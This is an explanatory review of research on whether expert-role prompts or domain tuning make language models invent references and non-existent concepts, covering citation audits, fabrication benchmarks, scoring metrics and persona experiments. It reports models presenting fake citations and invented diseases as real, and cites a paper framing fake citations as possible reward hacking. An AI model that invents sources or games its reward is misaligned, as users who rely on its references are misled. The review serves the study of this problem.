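# Does making a language model a domain expert, by prompt or by tuning, increase invented references and concepts?

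## What are fabricated references and concepts, and how is a model made an expert?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes describe nonexistent things as real, such as a journal article that nobody wrote or a disease that no doctor has ever diagnosed. People who use or build these systems often try to make them more reliable by turning them into experts, either by telling a model that it is a physician or a legal scholar or by training it further on medical or legal texts. It is not obvious whether either step reduces or increases these fabrications.

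An invented reference can look ordinary. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; Kalai finished in 2001. None of the models had searched the web. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes two large audits that found invented references in published papers.

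In the medical case, the researchers, not the model, supplied the invented name. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York wrote fictional patient scenarios and planted one made-up disease, symptom or test in each, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025) reports that a chatbot described one of the planted diseases, "Casper-Lew Syndrome", as a rare disorder of the nervous system that causes headaches, fever and a stiff neck. A chatbot also described "Helkand Disease", another invented condition, as a genetic disorder of the gut.

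### Fabrication and its neighbours

A model fabricates when it presents a non-existent reference, term, person or concept as real. "Hallucination", the more common word, is broader and covers any false or unsupported output, such as a miscounted letter. The made-up diseases are examples of non-existent concepts, which researchers invent and give plausible names to test models. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) creates such names by recombining pieces of real ones, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Any description of such a concept is a fabrication, since there is nothing to describe correctly. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer, or replying that the model does not know the term or that the term does not seem to exist.

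Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes a borderline case. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and chatbots came to present it as real. This meets the definition literally, but the chatbots were repeating something the researchers had invented. The question of whether expertise makes a model invent more concerns what the model adds itself.

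A wrong answer about a real thing is a different failure. Kalai and colleagues also asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three wrong dates in three attempts. He does have a birthday, and a wrong date is still a date. A wrong title, on the other hand, names a book that nobody wrote. *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* draws a similar line for autopsy reports. If the model gives the wrong weight for an organ, that is factual incorrectness; if a section on toxicology appears although the case file mentions no such testing, that is invention. (Its second category is a little wider than fabrication, because toxicology tests do exist. This one was simply absent from the file.)

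The line between error and fabrication is harder to draw for references, because a citation has many parts and any of them can be wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, distinguishes incomplete details and typing errors from entries that have no counterpart in the scholarly record. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, count a work as real if they can find one that matches, or nearly matches, on both title and author, so a wrong journal name is only a citation error. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, also forgives a wrong year or venue, but counts a real title paired with another real work's authors as fabricated, because the combination identifies a work that does not exist. Naboulsi concedes that this rule could be called arbitrary, but it does settle the dissertation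 case. ChatGPT's citation is fabricated because no dissertation by Kalai has the title it gave, though one could object that Kalai did write a dissertation and ChatGPT merely got its title wrong.

A reference can be real but fail to support the claim it is cited for, which is called misattribution. According to *MuninAI* (2026), CiteTracer, a framework for checking references, separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. Checking for misattribution takes longer than checking that a source exists, because somebody has to read the source, and the remedy is also different. Studies do not always separate the two problems in their totals. Naboulsi's main outcome counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is non-existent or "misgrounded", the paper's word for misattributed, although Naboulsi also reports the two separately.

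Overconfidence, or expressing more certainty than the evidence allows, is a different problem from fabrication, although people often treat them as the same because they so often occur together. A model can state something true with too much confidence, and it can also hedge while inventing. One of the short papers that Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples "not meant to represent actual sources". Jung and Gonen found invented material in answers that properly declined to describe a non-existent concept but then discussed supposedly related ones. Making a model sound less certain therefore does not necessarily reduce how much it invents.

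### How a model writes a reference

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Given a passage from a very large collection, training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the actual next piece of text more probable. The result, called a base model, writes by picking one likely piece of text after another, without looking anything up.

This process can easily produce convincing false references, because references are among the most regular kinds of text. A surname and initials are followed by a year, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal and page numbers. For a famous paper, the same string occurs so often in the training text that the likeliest continuation is the true one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites evidence that references grow more accurate as the cited paper's citation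 count rises, which suggests memorisation. For an obscure paper, the model has little more than the pattern. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, describes the typical result as a faultlessly formatted reference that attaches real authors to a fictitious title. The journal usually exists too. Even when the cited work is real, the title is the part most likely to be right and the DOI, a publication's digital identifier, is the part most likely to be wrong, as one would expect, since nobody can work out a DOI from a paper's subject.

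In 2023, Walters and Wilder were puzzled that many references were correct. They reasoned that if the software only predicted text, every reference should be fabricated or faulty. They guessed that it tried to recognise bibliographic data and copy it exactly. Memorisation seems a simpler explanation for the mixture of correct and faulty references, because it requires no special mechanism for references.

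Kalai and colleagues give the general point a mathematical form. Divide all plausible strings of text into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then set the base model a sorting test in which half the items come from the training distribution, here assumed free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The model "accepts" any string to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in what the model generates then obeys

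generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the accepted strings as a group and their true probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this first stage of training. The middle term is small whenever there are far more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, and a dissertation title has a practically unlimited number. The sorting error is the main term left, so a model that cannot tell real titles from plausible invented ones will also write invented ones.

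The bound is concrete for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models don't have to invent answers, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind. It would also be useless, and the practical difficulty is getting a model to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer.

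A system with search sends a query to a search engine or database and adds the results to the model's input, so the model can copy a reference instead of composing one. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search also often helps commercial chatbots abstain when asked about non-existent concepts, probably because the search returns nothing. They expect it to help less with rare real terms, which return a few matches that the model may still handle badly, and in languages where there is less to find. Hospitals and security agencies may not allow search at all.

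Connecting a model to a database does not guarantee accurate references either. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that the model may still invent or corrupt details while processing the search results, and Naboulsi notes that fabrication persists in commercial legal research tools that query a case-law database before answering. One reason is that the search can return the wrong case. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* describes a tool called clibib that avoids part of the problem by fetching the finished entry from an outside service, so the model doesn't have to write the reference itself.

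### Ways to make a model an expert

A base model is trained to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is the set of later stages that turn it into a chatbot. The openly released Tülu 3 models, which Naboulsi tests stage by stage, show the usual order. Their developers trained Meta's base model Llama 3.1 on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Nearly every public chatbot has been through some version of this process before anyone tries to make it a domain expert.

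The easiest way to try to make a model an expert is to tell it that it is one. An expert-role prompt, also called an expert persona, is an instruction such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". A user can type it before a question, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation, is usually hidden from the user, and applies to every reply. In either place, the instruction doesn't change the model's weights. It teaches the model nothing new about hearts, and the role ends if the instruction is deleted.

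Role prompts usually come with other instructions. Walters and Wilder began each of theirs with "I want you to act as an academic researcher" and then asked, in the same message, for a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. A prompt can also request sources without assigning a role, as Naboulsi does by asking for at least two academic citations. When a prompt does both, an invented reference in the answer could be due to either the role or the request for sources.

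Unlike prompting, domain tuning changes the model's weights. A developer trains a general model further on one field, using one or both of two methods. The first is to continue training the model to predict text, using the field's own writing, such as journal articles, textbooks and court judgments. This exposes the model to more of the field's facts and names, and to much more of its prose. The second is to train the model on questions or tasks paired with good answers, such as those in MedINST, a collection that covers 133 biomedical language tasks. This teaches the form of a good answer at least as much as the content.

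To see what tuning does, we have to compare the tuned model with the closest general model. Jung and Gonen pair two biomedical models, BioMistral and MedGemma, and a legal one, SaulLM, with general models from the Mistral and Gemma families. They call these general models "base counterparts", which can be confusing because the versions they test have all been through post-training, so "parent model" is a safer name.

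A user who writes "I am a cardiologist; what is Casper-Lew Syndrome?" describes the reader as an expert but assigns the model no expertise. The model might respond with more technical language, or be less likely to question a term that a specialist appears to take for granted. Experiments on prompts that call the user an expert are weak evidence about prompts that call the model one, and the reverse is also true.

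### Two opposed expectations

Making a model an expert might bring out better knowledge. A general model has learned from text by cardiologists and by people who know little about hearts, and a role prompt might steer it towards what the cardiologists wrote. Tuning might add facts it never had. Real specialists are also quite good at spotting fake terms because they know roughly what their field contains, and Jung and Gonen expected that training a model on a field's data would help it do the same. More generally, *A guide to prompt design*, written for people who build healthcare simulations, says that precise prompts with enough context reduce fabrication, though this claim is about careful prompting, not expert roles.

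The opposite expectation is that a model takes on an expert's manner without the knowledge, and so invents more. Experts give exact names and dates, they cite sources, and people come to them for answers. A model that imitates this without knowing more would have to supply more such details, and would be less likely to leave out the ones it doesn't know. Its inventions would also be harder to catch. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that readers find a false health claim credible when it is written in fluent medical language, but this leaves open whether the expert manner makes a model invent more. The suspicion that it does comes partly from psychology, where people who feel expert in a subject have claimed to know things in it that do not exist.

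If the hopeful view is right, a model in the role of a neurologist will more often reply that it knows of no such condition as Casper-Lew Syndrome, whereas if the suspicious view is right, it will list more symptoms. Both views could be partly right, because tuning a model on neurology could help it answer more questions about real diseases correctly and also make it more likely to describe an invented one.

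## How is fabrication measured?

We measure fabricated references by checking each reference a model gives against the record of published work. For concepts, we ask the model about ones that don't exist and count how often it answers instead of abstaining. Both methods produce errors, and the errors for references are large enough to change which model looks worst.

### Looking up a reference

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, write 84 short papers. They then checked all 636 cited works by hand, searching Google Scholar, Scopus, WorldCat, Amazon and other sources. When an article didn't turn up, they browsed the journal issue that should have contained it. They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of those GPT-4 cited did not exist. Walters and Wilder counted mistakes in real references separately, and found a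 wrong date, page number or other substantive detail in 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's. Both models are long out of date. Checking by hand is careful but slow, and larger studies use software.

In one of the largest audits, Naser gave ten commercial models the same requests for literature on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. Some requests were for at least eight papers from memory, with an instruction to cite only papers the model was confident existed. Others included a list of papers from which the model had to pick five. None of the models searched the web. Their answers contained 69,557 citations.

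The software first has to find each reference in the answer and split it into authors, title, journal, year and DOI. Naser does this with search patterns, such as a surname followed by a year in brackets. Small errors are common. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, checked 115 citations by hand and found that their software had split 87% of them correctly but had made a mistake in the title of 11. A garbled title may match nothing, so a parsing error can make a real reference look fabricated. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, partly address this by having a language model reread the original text and extract the details again when a reference has no match. The software then repeats the search.

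Naser's software then looks up each citation in three databases in turn. Crossref holds the details publishers register with their DOIs, OpenAlex covers more preprints and open-access work, and Semantic Scholar adds papers in computer science and biomedicine. Abu Ahmad and colleagues use only Crossref, searching it by DOI and title. In practice their search relies almost entirely on titles, because only 6 of their 115 hand-checked citations included a DOI.

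A search returns the nearest candidates. To decide whether one of them is the cited work, Naser's software scores each out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. The title's points depend on the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match and 65 to 79 is a "probable" one, but in the main results Naser counts everything below 80 as hallucinated.

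This scoring penalizes shortened titles heavily. Suppose a model cites Naser's own paper with the right author and year but gives the title as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, without the long subtitle. The short title has 7 words and the full title has 22 distinct ones, so the title earns 7/22 of 60 points, or about 19. The author and year add 40, for a total of 59. If the database lists only the full title, the software will classify this real paper as a fabrication, even though many people would cite it the same way.

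Abu Ahmad et al. and Xu et al. compare only titles and accept a match at about 90% similarity. Ignoring the year avoids false mismatches with preprints, which often have a different date from the published version. But comparing only titles also lets through a real title with the wrong authors, which Naboulsi would count as fabricated. In the hand-checked sample, a similarity threshold of 80% let 24 invented references pass as real. At 90%, eight passed and the software wrongly rejected three real ones, while at 95% it rejected about one real reference in six.

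A missing match shows only that these databases returned no similar title. The work might be a report, or a chapter in a book that the databases list only as a whole. Naser tested how often real works go unmatched by having another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 225 of the citations. All 75 confirmed matches in the sample were real, as were 71 of the 75 probable matches and 8 of the 75 citations that had scored below 65. The main results treat probable matches as hallucinated.

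Under the main criterion, 42% of the 69,557 citations count as hallucinated. But more than half of those are probable matches, and nearly all the probable matches in the sample were real. If we apply the sample's proportions to each group, the share of invented or untraceable citations falls to about 17%. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and the checker is a language model, but it suggests that the looser threshold of 65 is much more accurate.

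How reliable a "not found" result is also depends on what the software is checking. Xu and colleagues ran theirs on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security, and it flagged 2,530, or about one in a thousand. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged citations and confirmed only 739 as invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. Nearly all references in published papers are real, so even a very small error rate produces more false alarms than true finds. In chatbot answers, where invented references are common, most flags from the same software should be correct.

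### Rates for particular models

Naser's results for each model show how much the threshold affects the measured fabrication rate. Each column gives the share of a model's citations that scored too low to count as real.

| Model | Hallucinated if below 80 | Hallucinated if below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
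| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The headline range, 11.4% to 56.8%, uses the stricter threshold. Under the looser one, the worst model's rate is about two and a half times the best model's, rather than five times, and Kimi K2.5 replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the worst model. GPT-5-mini is best under both thresholds. Claude Haiku 4.5 does worse than its predecessor under both, so a newer model is not always more reliable.

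Naser reports rates of 55.0% and 74.1% for two ways of wording the request, and no average of the two could give the overall rate of 42%. The most likely explanation is that the overall rate includes answers in which models picked papers from a supplied list and had little need to invent any. If so, those answers make the rates in the table understate how often models invent references from memory, although the strict threshold has the opposite effect. The rates are safer for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model invents references.

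The hallucination rate also varies by subject. By the strict criterion, 26.6% of the citations on language technology and AI were hallucinated, compared with 50.1% of those on structural engineering. If a study tested a model with an expert role on engineering questions and a model without the role on AI questions, it would find a large difference that the role didn't cause.

Comparisons between studies are even riskier. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found fabrication rates from 14.23% to 94.93%. That range is much wider than Naser's, and much of it is higher, even though computer science includes the field where Naser's models did best. The two studies used different models, requests and matching software, and it is impossible to tell from the totals which of these was responsible.

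### Newer models and models with search

Naser tested small and mid-range models, but not extended-reasoning models or large models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. None of the audits described here tested the leading models of late 2026, with or without search. The closest evidence comes from slightly older systems, and most of it measures something other than whole references.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, includes a test of several large open models from 2026 working without internet access. The test checks the references that models mention in their reasoning traces, the working they write out before and alongside an answer. For the four newest models, which included DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, a search agent judged between 13.8% and 21.0% of the mentions to be fake. These problems are unusually hard, and a model writing out its working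 may name a half-remembered paper that it would not put in a bibliography.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* measures errors in single fields, such as the volume or venue, of references stored in the common BibTeX format. GPT-5 fabricated 2.2% of the fields, the highest share among the three models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often left a field out, doing so in 13.8% of cases. The 2.2% rate is far below Naser's figures, but it counts fields, not whole entries. Each entry has many fields, and fewer than half of GPT-5's entries were entirely correct.

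In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems with search. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the address as hallucinated if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page once existed. By this test, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses had probably never existed, depending on the system. The "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, 13.3%.

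Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the archive lacks some real pages that disappeared before anyone saved a copy, and these gaps inflate the rates. The rates also measure invented web addresses rather than invented references. A real paper can come with a dead link, and a working link can lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim. We therefore cannot use the 3% to 13% to determine how much search reduces the rates in the table above.

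In a second test, Rao and colleagues used their newest models, and 8.5% of the web addresses from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed. These figures include pages that had merely gone offline. When the models checked their own links with a small tool and corrected them before answering, the share of confirmed dead links dropped below 1%. So the lookup that researchers use to measure fabrication can also remove most of it, at least for web addresses.

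### Counting citations or counting answers

Researchers can report the share of citations that are fabricated or the share of answers that contain at least one fabrication. The two can be far apart. If each citation has a probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others, then an answer with n citations contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each citation has an independent 10% chance of being fabricated, an answer with two citations has a 19% chance of containing a fabrication, and an answer with ten has a 65% chance. A model can therefore produce more faulty answers by citing more, even if each citation is just as reliable.

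*ResearchMath-14K* reports that, across eight models and 720 traces, 17.6% of the mentions of references were fake and 54.0% of the traces contained at least one fake. The average trace had nearly 28 mentions, so if fakes had occurred independently of one another, almost every trace would have contained one. They must have been concentrated in certain traces, probably because some models cite far more than others and some problems belong to obscure fields.

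The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between Qwen3 235B and its successor Qwen3.5 397B, the fake share of mentions fell from 22.2% to 14.7%, but the number of fakes in the average trace rose slightly, from 4.5 to 4.8, because the newer model mentioned many more references. The share is the more useful measure for a reader deciding whether to trust a particular citation. The number of fakes in each answer matters more to someone who has to check every reference before filing a legal brief.

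The difference between the rate per citation and the rate per document is even larger in published papers, because their reference lists are long. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid citations, about 0.03% of all those they examined, but 1.07% of the papers contained at least one.

Whether a study counts answers or citations matters for testing expert roles, because a model in the role of a scholar may well cite more. Suppose the role raises the number of citations per answer from two to ten, and each citation still has a 10% chance of being fabricated. The share of answers with at least one fabricated citation would more than triple, while the share of fabricated citations would stay at 10%. Both results would be right, so it helps to know the number of citations as well as either rate.

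### A score that combines accuracy and quantity

A model can also lower its fabrication rate by citing less. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 citations and Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952 in response to the same requests. Naser suggests that the developers may have trained GPT-5-mini to cite only when its confidence is high. That is desirable up to a point, but a model that cites almost nothing is of little use.

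Abu Ahmad and colleagues, who use their measure to compare science-tuned models with the general models they came from, try to deal with this by rewarding quantity as well. Their score, CiteVal, combines two numbers for each answer. Precision is the share of citations that are real, v/n, where v is the number of real citations and n is the total. Recall is min(v/M, 1), where M is the median number of citations across all models and prompts, which in their study was 5. An answer with five or more real citations has full recall. CiteVal is the harmonic mean of the two:

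CiteVal = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with more fabricated citations can have a higher CiteVal score. For example, if an answer has four citations and one is real, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.2 and CiteVal is 0.22. If a second answer has ten citations and two are real, it contains eight fabrications instead of three, but CiteVal rises to 0.27 because recall doubles to 0.4 while precision falls only to 0.2.

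As long as an answer has no more than M real citations, CiteVal simplifies to 2v/(n + M). Another real citation adds two to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, whereas an invented one only adds one to the bottom. An answer with one real citation in four can therefore add one more real citation and seven invented ones and still score slightly higher. The same effect occurs in good answers. Three real citations with no invented ones score 0.75, while five real citations and one invented one score 0.91.

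An answer that declines to cite anything has a recall of zero, so it gets no credit, the same as an answer whose references are all invented. CiteVal is a reasonable measure of how useful a model's references are, especially to someone who will check them all and discard the bad ones, but a poor measure of how much the model invents. A fall in the average could mean more fabrications, fewer real references or more refusals, and we need n and v to tell these apart.

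### Asking about things that do not exist

When researchers use non-existent concepts, they don't have to search for each item a model produces, because they have already checked that the concepts don't exist. Jung and Gonen's benchmark, PhantomBench, contains more than 60,000 such concepts. To make a term, their software takes a real one from medicine, science or law and replaces half its words with words from other terms or with blends such as "entermolecule", which joins the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule". To make a name, it combines a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".

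The software then searches for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books and other text. It tries four capitalization patterns and discards the candidate if any of them appears even once. A term's absence from Dolma is strong evidence, but not proof, that it was not in use when the collection ended in 2023. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a term could have been missing from the collection or have entered the language later.

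A harder problem is that people can understand some new phrases without having seen them before. One benchmark item, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the term for skin inflammation, so a model that explains it as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made a sensible guess at what someone would mean by it. The scoring treats this guess the same as an invented history of "entermolecule chemistry". Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, which is reassuring about the set as a whole, but they rated the invented names as less specific than real names.

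Jung and Gonen ask directly whether each item exists, and also ask questions that presuppose it does, such as what it means, when it began or where it happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each answer abstains. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that do not abstain, which for these items equals the false-alarm rate. On 120 sample answers, Gemini's judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another.

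Six widely used open models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, answered questions about the whole set. On average, they treated an item as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. On a smaller set of invented terms, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger commercial model, were 2.8% and 35.0%. So these models often have enough information to doubt a term but still describe it when the question presupposes that it exists. Measuring fabrication only by asking whether a term exists would miss most of the problem.

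Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave a meaning for 50.9% of the invented terms, about twice the share for the 8-billion-parameter version. Among the Qwen 3 models, the rates generally fell as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Models tuned for medicine and law sometimes did better than general ones and sometimes worse.

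Scoring each answer as either an abstention or a fabrication is crude, because an answer can abstain and still invent related things. Jung and Gonen found false or invented claims in 11 of the 64 abstentions they read. The test still seems relevant to ordinary use, because models that abstained more on invented items also tended to abstain more on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.76, against 0.32 for common real ones).

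### Knowing more or claiming less

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest rates of the six models on the full benchmark, at 7.3% and 9.1%. Gemma 3 12B had the highest, at 73.3%. When Jung and Gonen asked about common concepts that do exist, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the similarly cautious Qwen 3 8B were also among the models that abstained most. Their low rates therefore probably came partly from a general tendency to abstain, and not only from being better at telling real terms from invented ones.

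We need real items as well as invented ones to separate the two explanations. Psychologists have the same problem with memory tests, where some people say "yes, I remember that" more readily than others. They often handle it with signal detection theory, which uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real items that a person or model treats as real, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-existent items that it treats as real.

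The theory assumes that every item feels familiar to some degree, and that real items feel more familiar on average, although the two groups overlap. The person or model says "I know this" whenever the familiarity passes some threshold. If familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, two measures describe the results:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and shows how well a person or model tells real items from invented ones. The second, c, is the response criterion. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages and negative when a lower threshold leads the person or model to claim knowledge more freely.

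Suppose that a model without any role accepts 80% of real diseases and 20% of invented ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, and c is 0. When told that it is a physician, the model accepts 90% of the real diseases and 34% of the invented ones. Now z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −0.41, so d′ is still about 1.7, but c has fallen to −0.43. The role has made the model more likely to accept both real and invented diseases without improving its ability to tell them apart, so correct recognitions and fabrications increase together.

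The role would appear to have made the model more knowledgeable if the test included only real diseases, and less reliable if it included only invented ones. A real gain in knowledge would instead raise d′. For example, if the hit rate stayed at 80% and the false-alarm rate fell to 10%, d′ would rise to about 2.1.

These measures have limits when applied to language models. A model that recognises a real disease but describes it wrongly still scores a hit, so d′ measures recognition, not the quality of the description. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite, so researchers have to adjust them slightly first. The measures also need a fixed list of real and invented items. There is no such list when a model writes its own bibliography, because we can't tell which real papers it could have cited but didn't. A researcher could get round this by showing the model a mixture of real and invented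 references and asking which ones exist, but a model that does well at that may still invent references when it writes its own.

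## Does telling a model that it is an expert make it invent more?

Telling a model that it is an expert rarely makes it more accurate. We know less about whether it makes the model invent more, because most experiments on expert roles use questions that give the model no opportunity to invent anything. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, five of eight models gave slightly more unsupported detail when they had a role, apparently because the role led them to write more.

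### Expert roles and accuracy

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest that developers assign models a role, with examples such as "You are a world-class Python developer". In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on six OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Their questions came from two difficult multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65%. They also took 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts called the model a world-class expert in the question's own field, while others named a neighbouring or unrelated field. Three other prompts gave the model a role with little knowledge: a layperson,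 a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

No expert role reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond, even when the role matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found that no expert role significantly improved the scores of five of the six models, and they counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score rose with all five expert roles, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same family, showed no such gain. Its one significant improvement on GPQA Diamond came from the role of a young child, which added 9.8 points. That result is poor evidence that pretending to be a child helps with PhD-level chemistry, and we should treat an isolated gain from an expert role with the same caution.

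The roles with little knowledge often lowered scores, and all three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond. So a role can affect a model's performance, but mostly for the worse. This makes sense, because telling a model that it is an expert gives it no new facts, while a model can easily leave out or garble facts it already has.

Even without a role, the prompt told the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an expert role to that description, and a plainer baseline might have given slightly different results.

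Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reached a more favourable verdict with nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Some of their roles were the same for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". A language model wrote others to fit the individual question, at three levels of specialisation, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization. For each role p and task T, they calculated the role's advantage:

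advantage(p, T) = score(p, T) − score(no role, T)

The standard required only that an expert role not significantly lower a model's score on a task. Depending on the model and the kind of role, between 78% and 100% of tasks met this standard. With roles at the middle level of specialisation, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. The most specialised roles lowered Gemma 2 27B's score on six of the 27 tasks and raised it on three.

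Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. Performance fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst result among the twelve irrelevant details they tried on a task, so a typical name probably does much less damage. They also used search patterns to extract the models' answers, so an answer in an unexpected format might have counted as wrong. Still, if a favourite colour can lower a score, a small change after adding "You are a physician" doesn't show that the medical expertise mattered.

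Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found clearer harm. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades written answers out of ten, expert roles raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered them for coding by 0.65 and for the humanities by 0.20. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. When told it was a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

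Most of the paper describes PRISM, a method for keeping a role's benefits without its drawbacks. The model answers questions with and without an expert role and judges which answer is better. Further training then teaches it to answer as it did in the role, but only on the kinds of request where the role helped.

### Why these results differ

Basil and colleagues found that expert roles usually made no significant difference, and so did Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Their conclusions differ more than their results because Basil and colleagues asked whether roles help, so they counted no difference as a failure, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked whether roles do harm, so they counted it as a success.

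The losses on MMLU are harder to reconcile with the other results. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and learns tone, format and how to follow instructions in post-training. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens the habits from post-training and interferes with recalling facts. This would explain why longer roles lowered MMLU scores more but improved writing and formatting more, and why models trained more heavily to follow system prompts tended to lose more accuracy.

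The explanation works less well on MT-Bench. Hu and colleagues say a role can damage reasoning without examples, yet expert roles raised the reasoning score by 0.40. Scores also rose on science and engineering questions, which require many facts. They attribute these gains to better-structured answers, which is plausible, especially when a language model does the grading. But a theory that explains losses by poorer recall and gains by better formatting can fit almost any result.

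Some gains may have nothing to do with expertise. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On average, every role they tried raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not the role matched the subject. They think a longer prompt was enough to make the models reason more.

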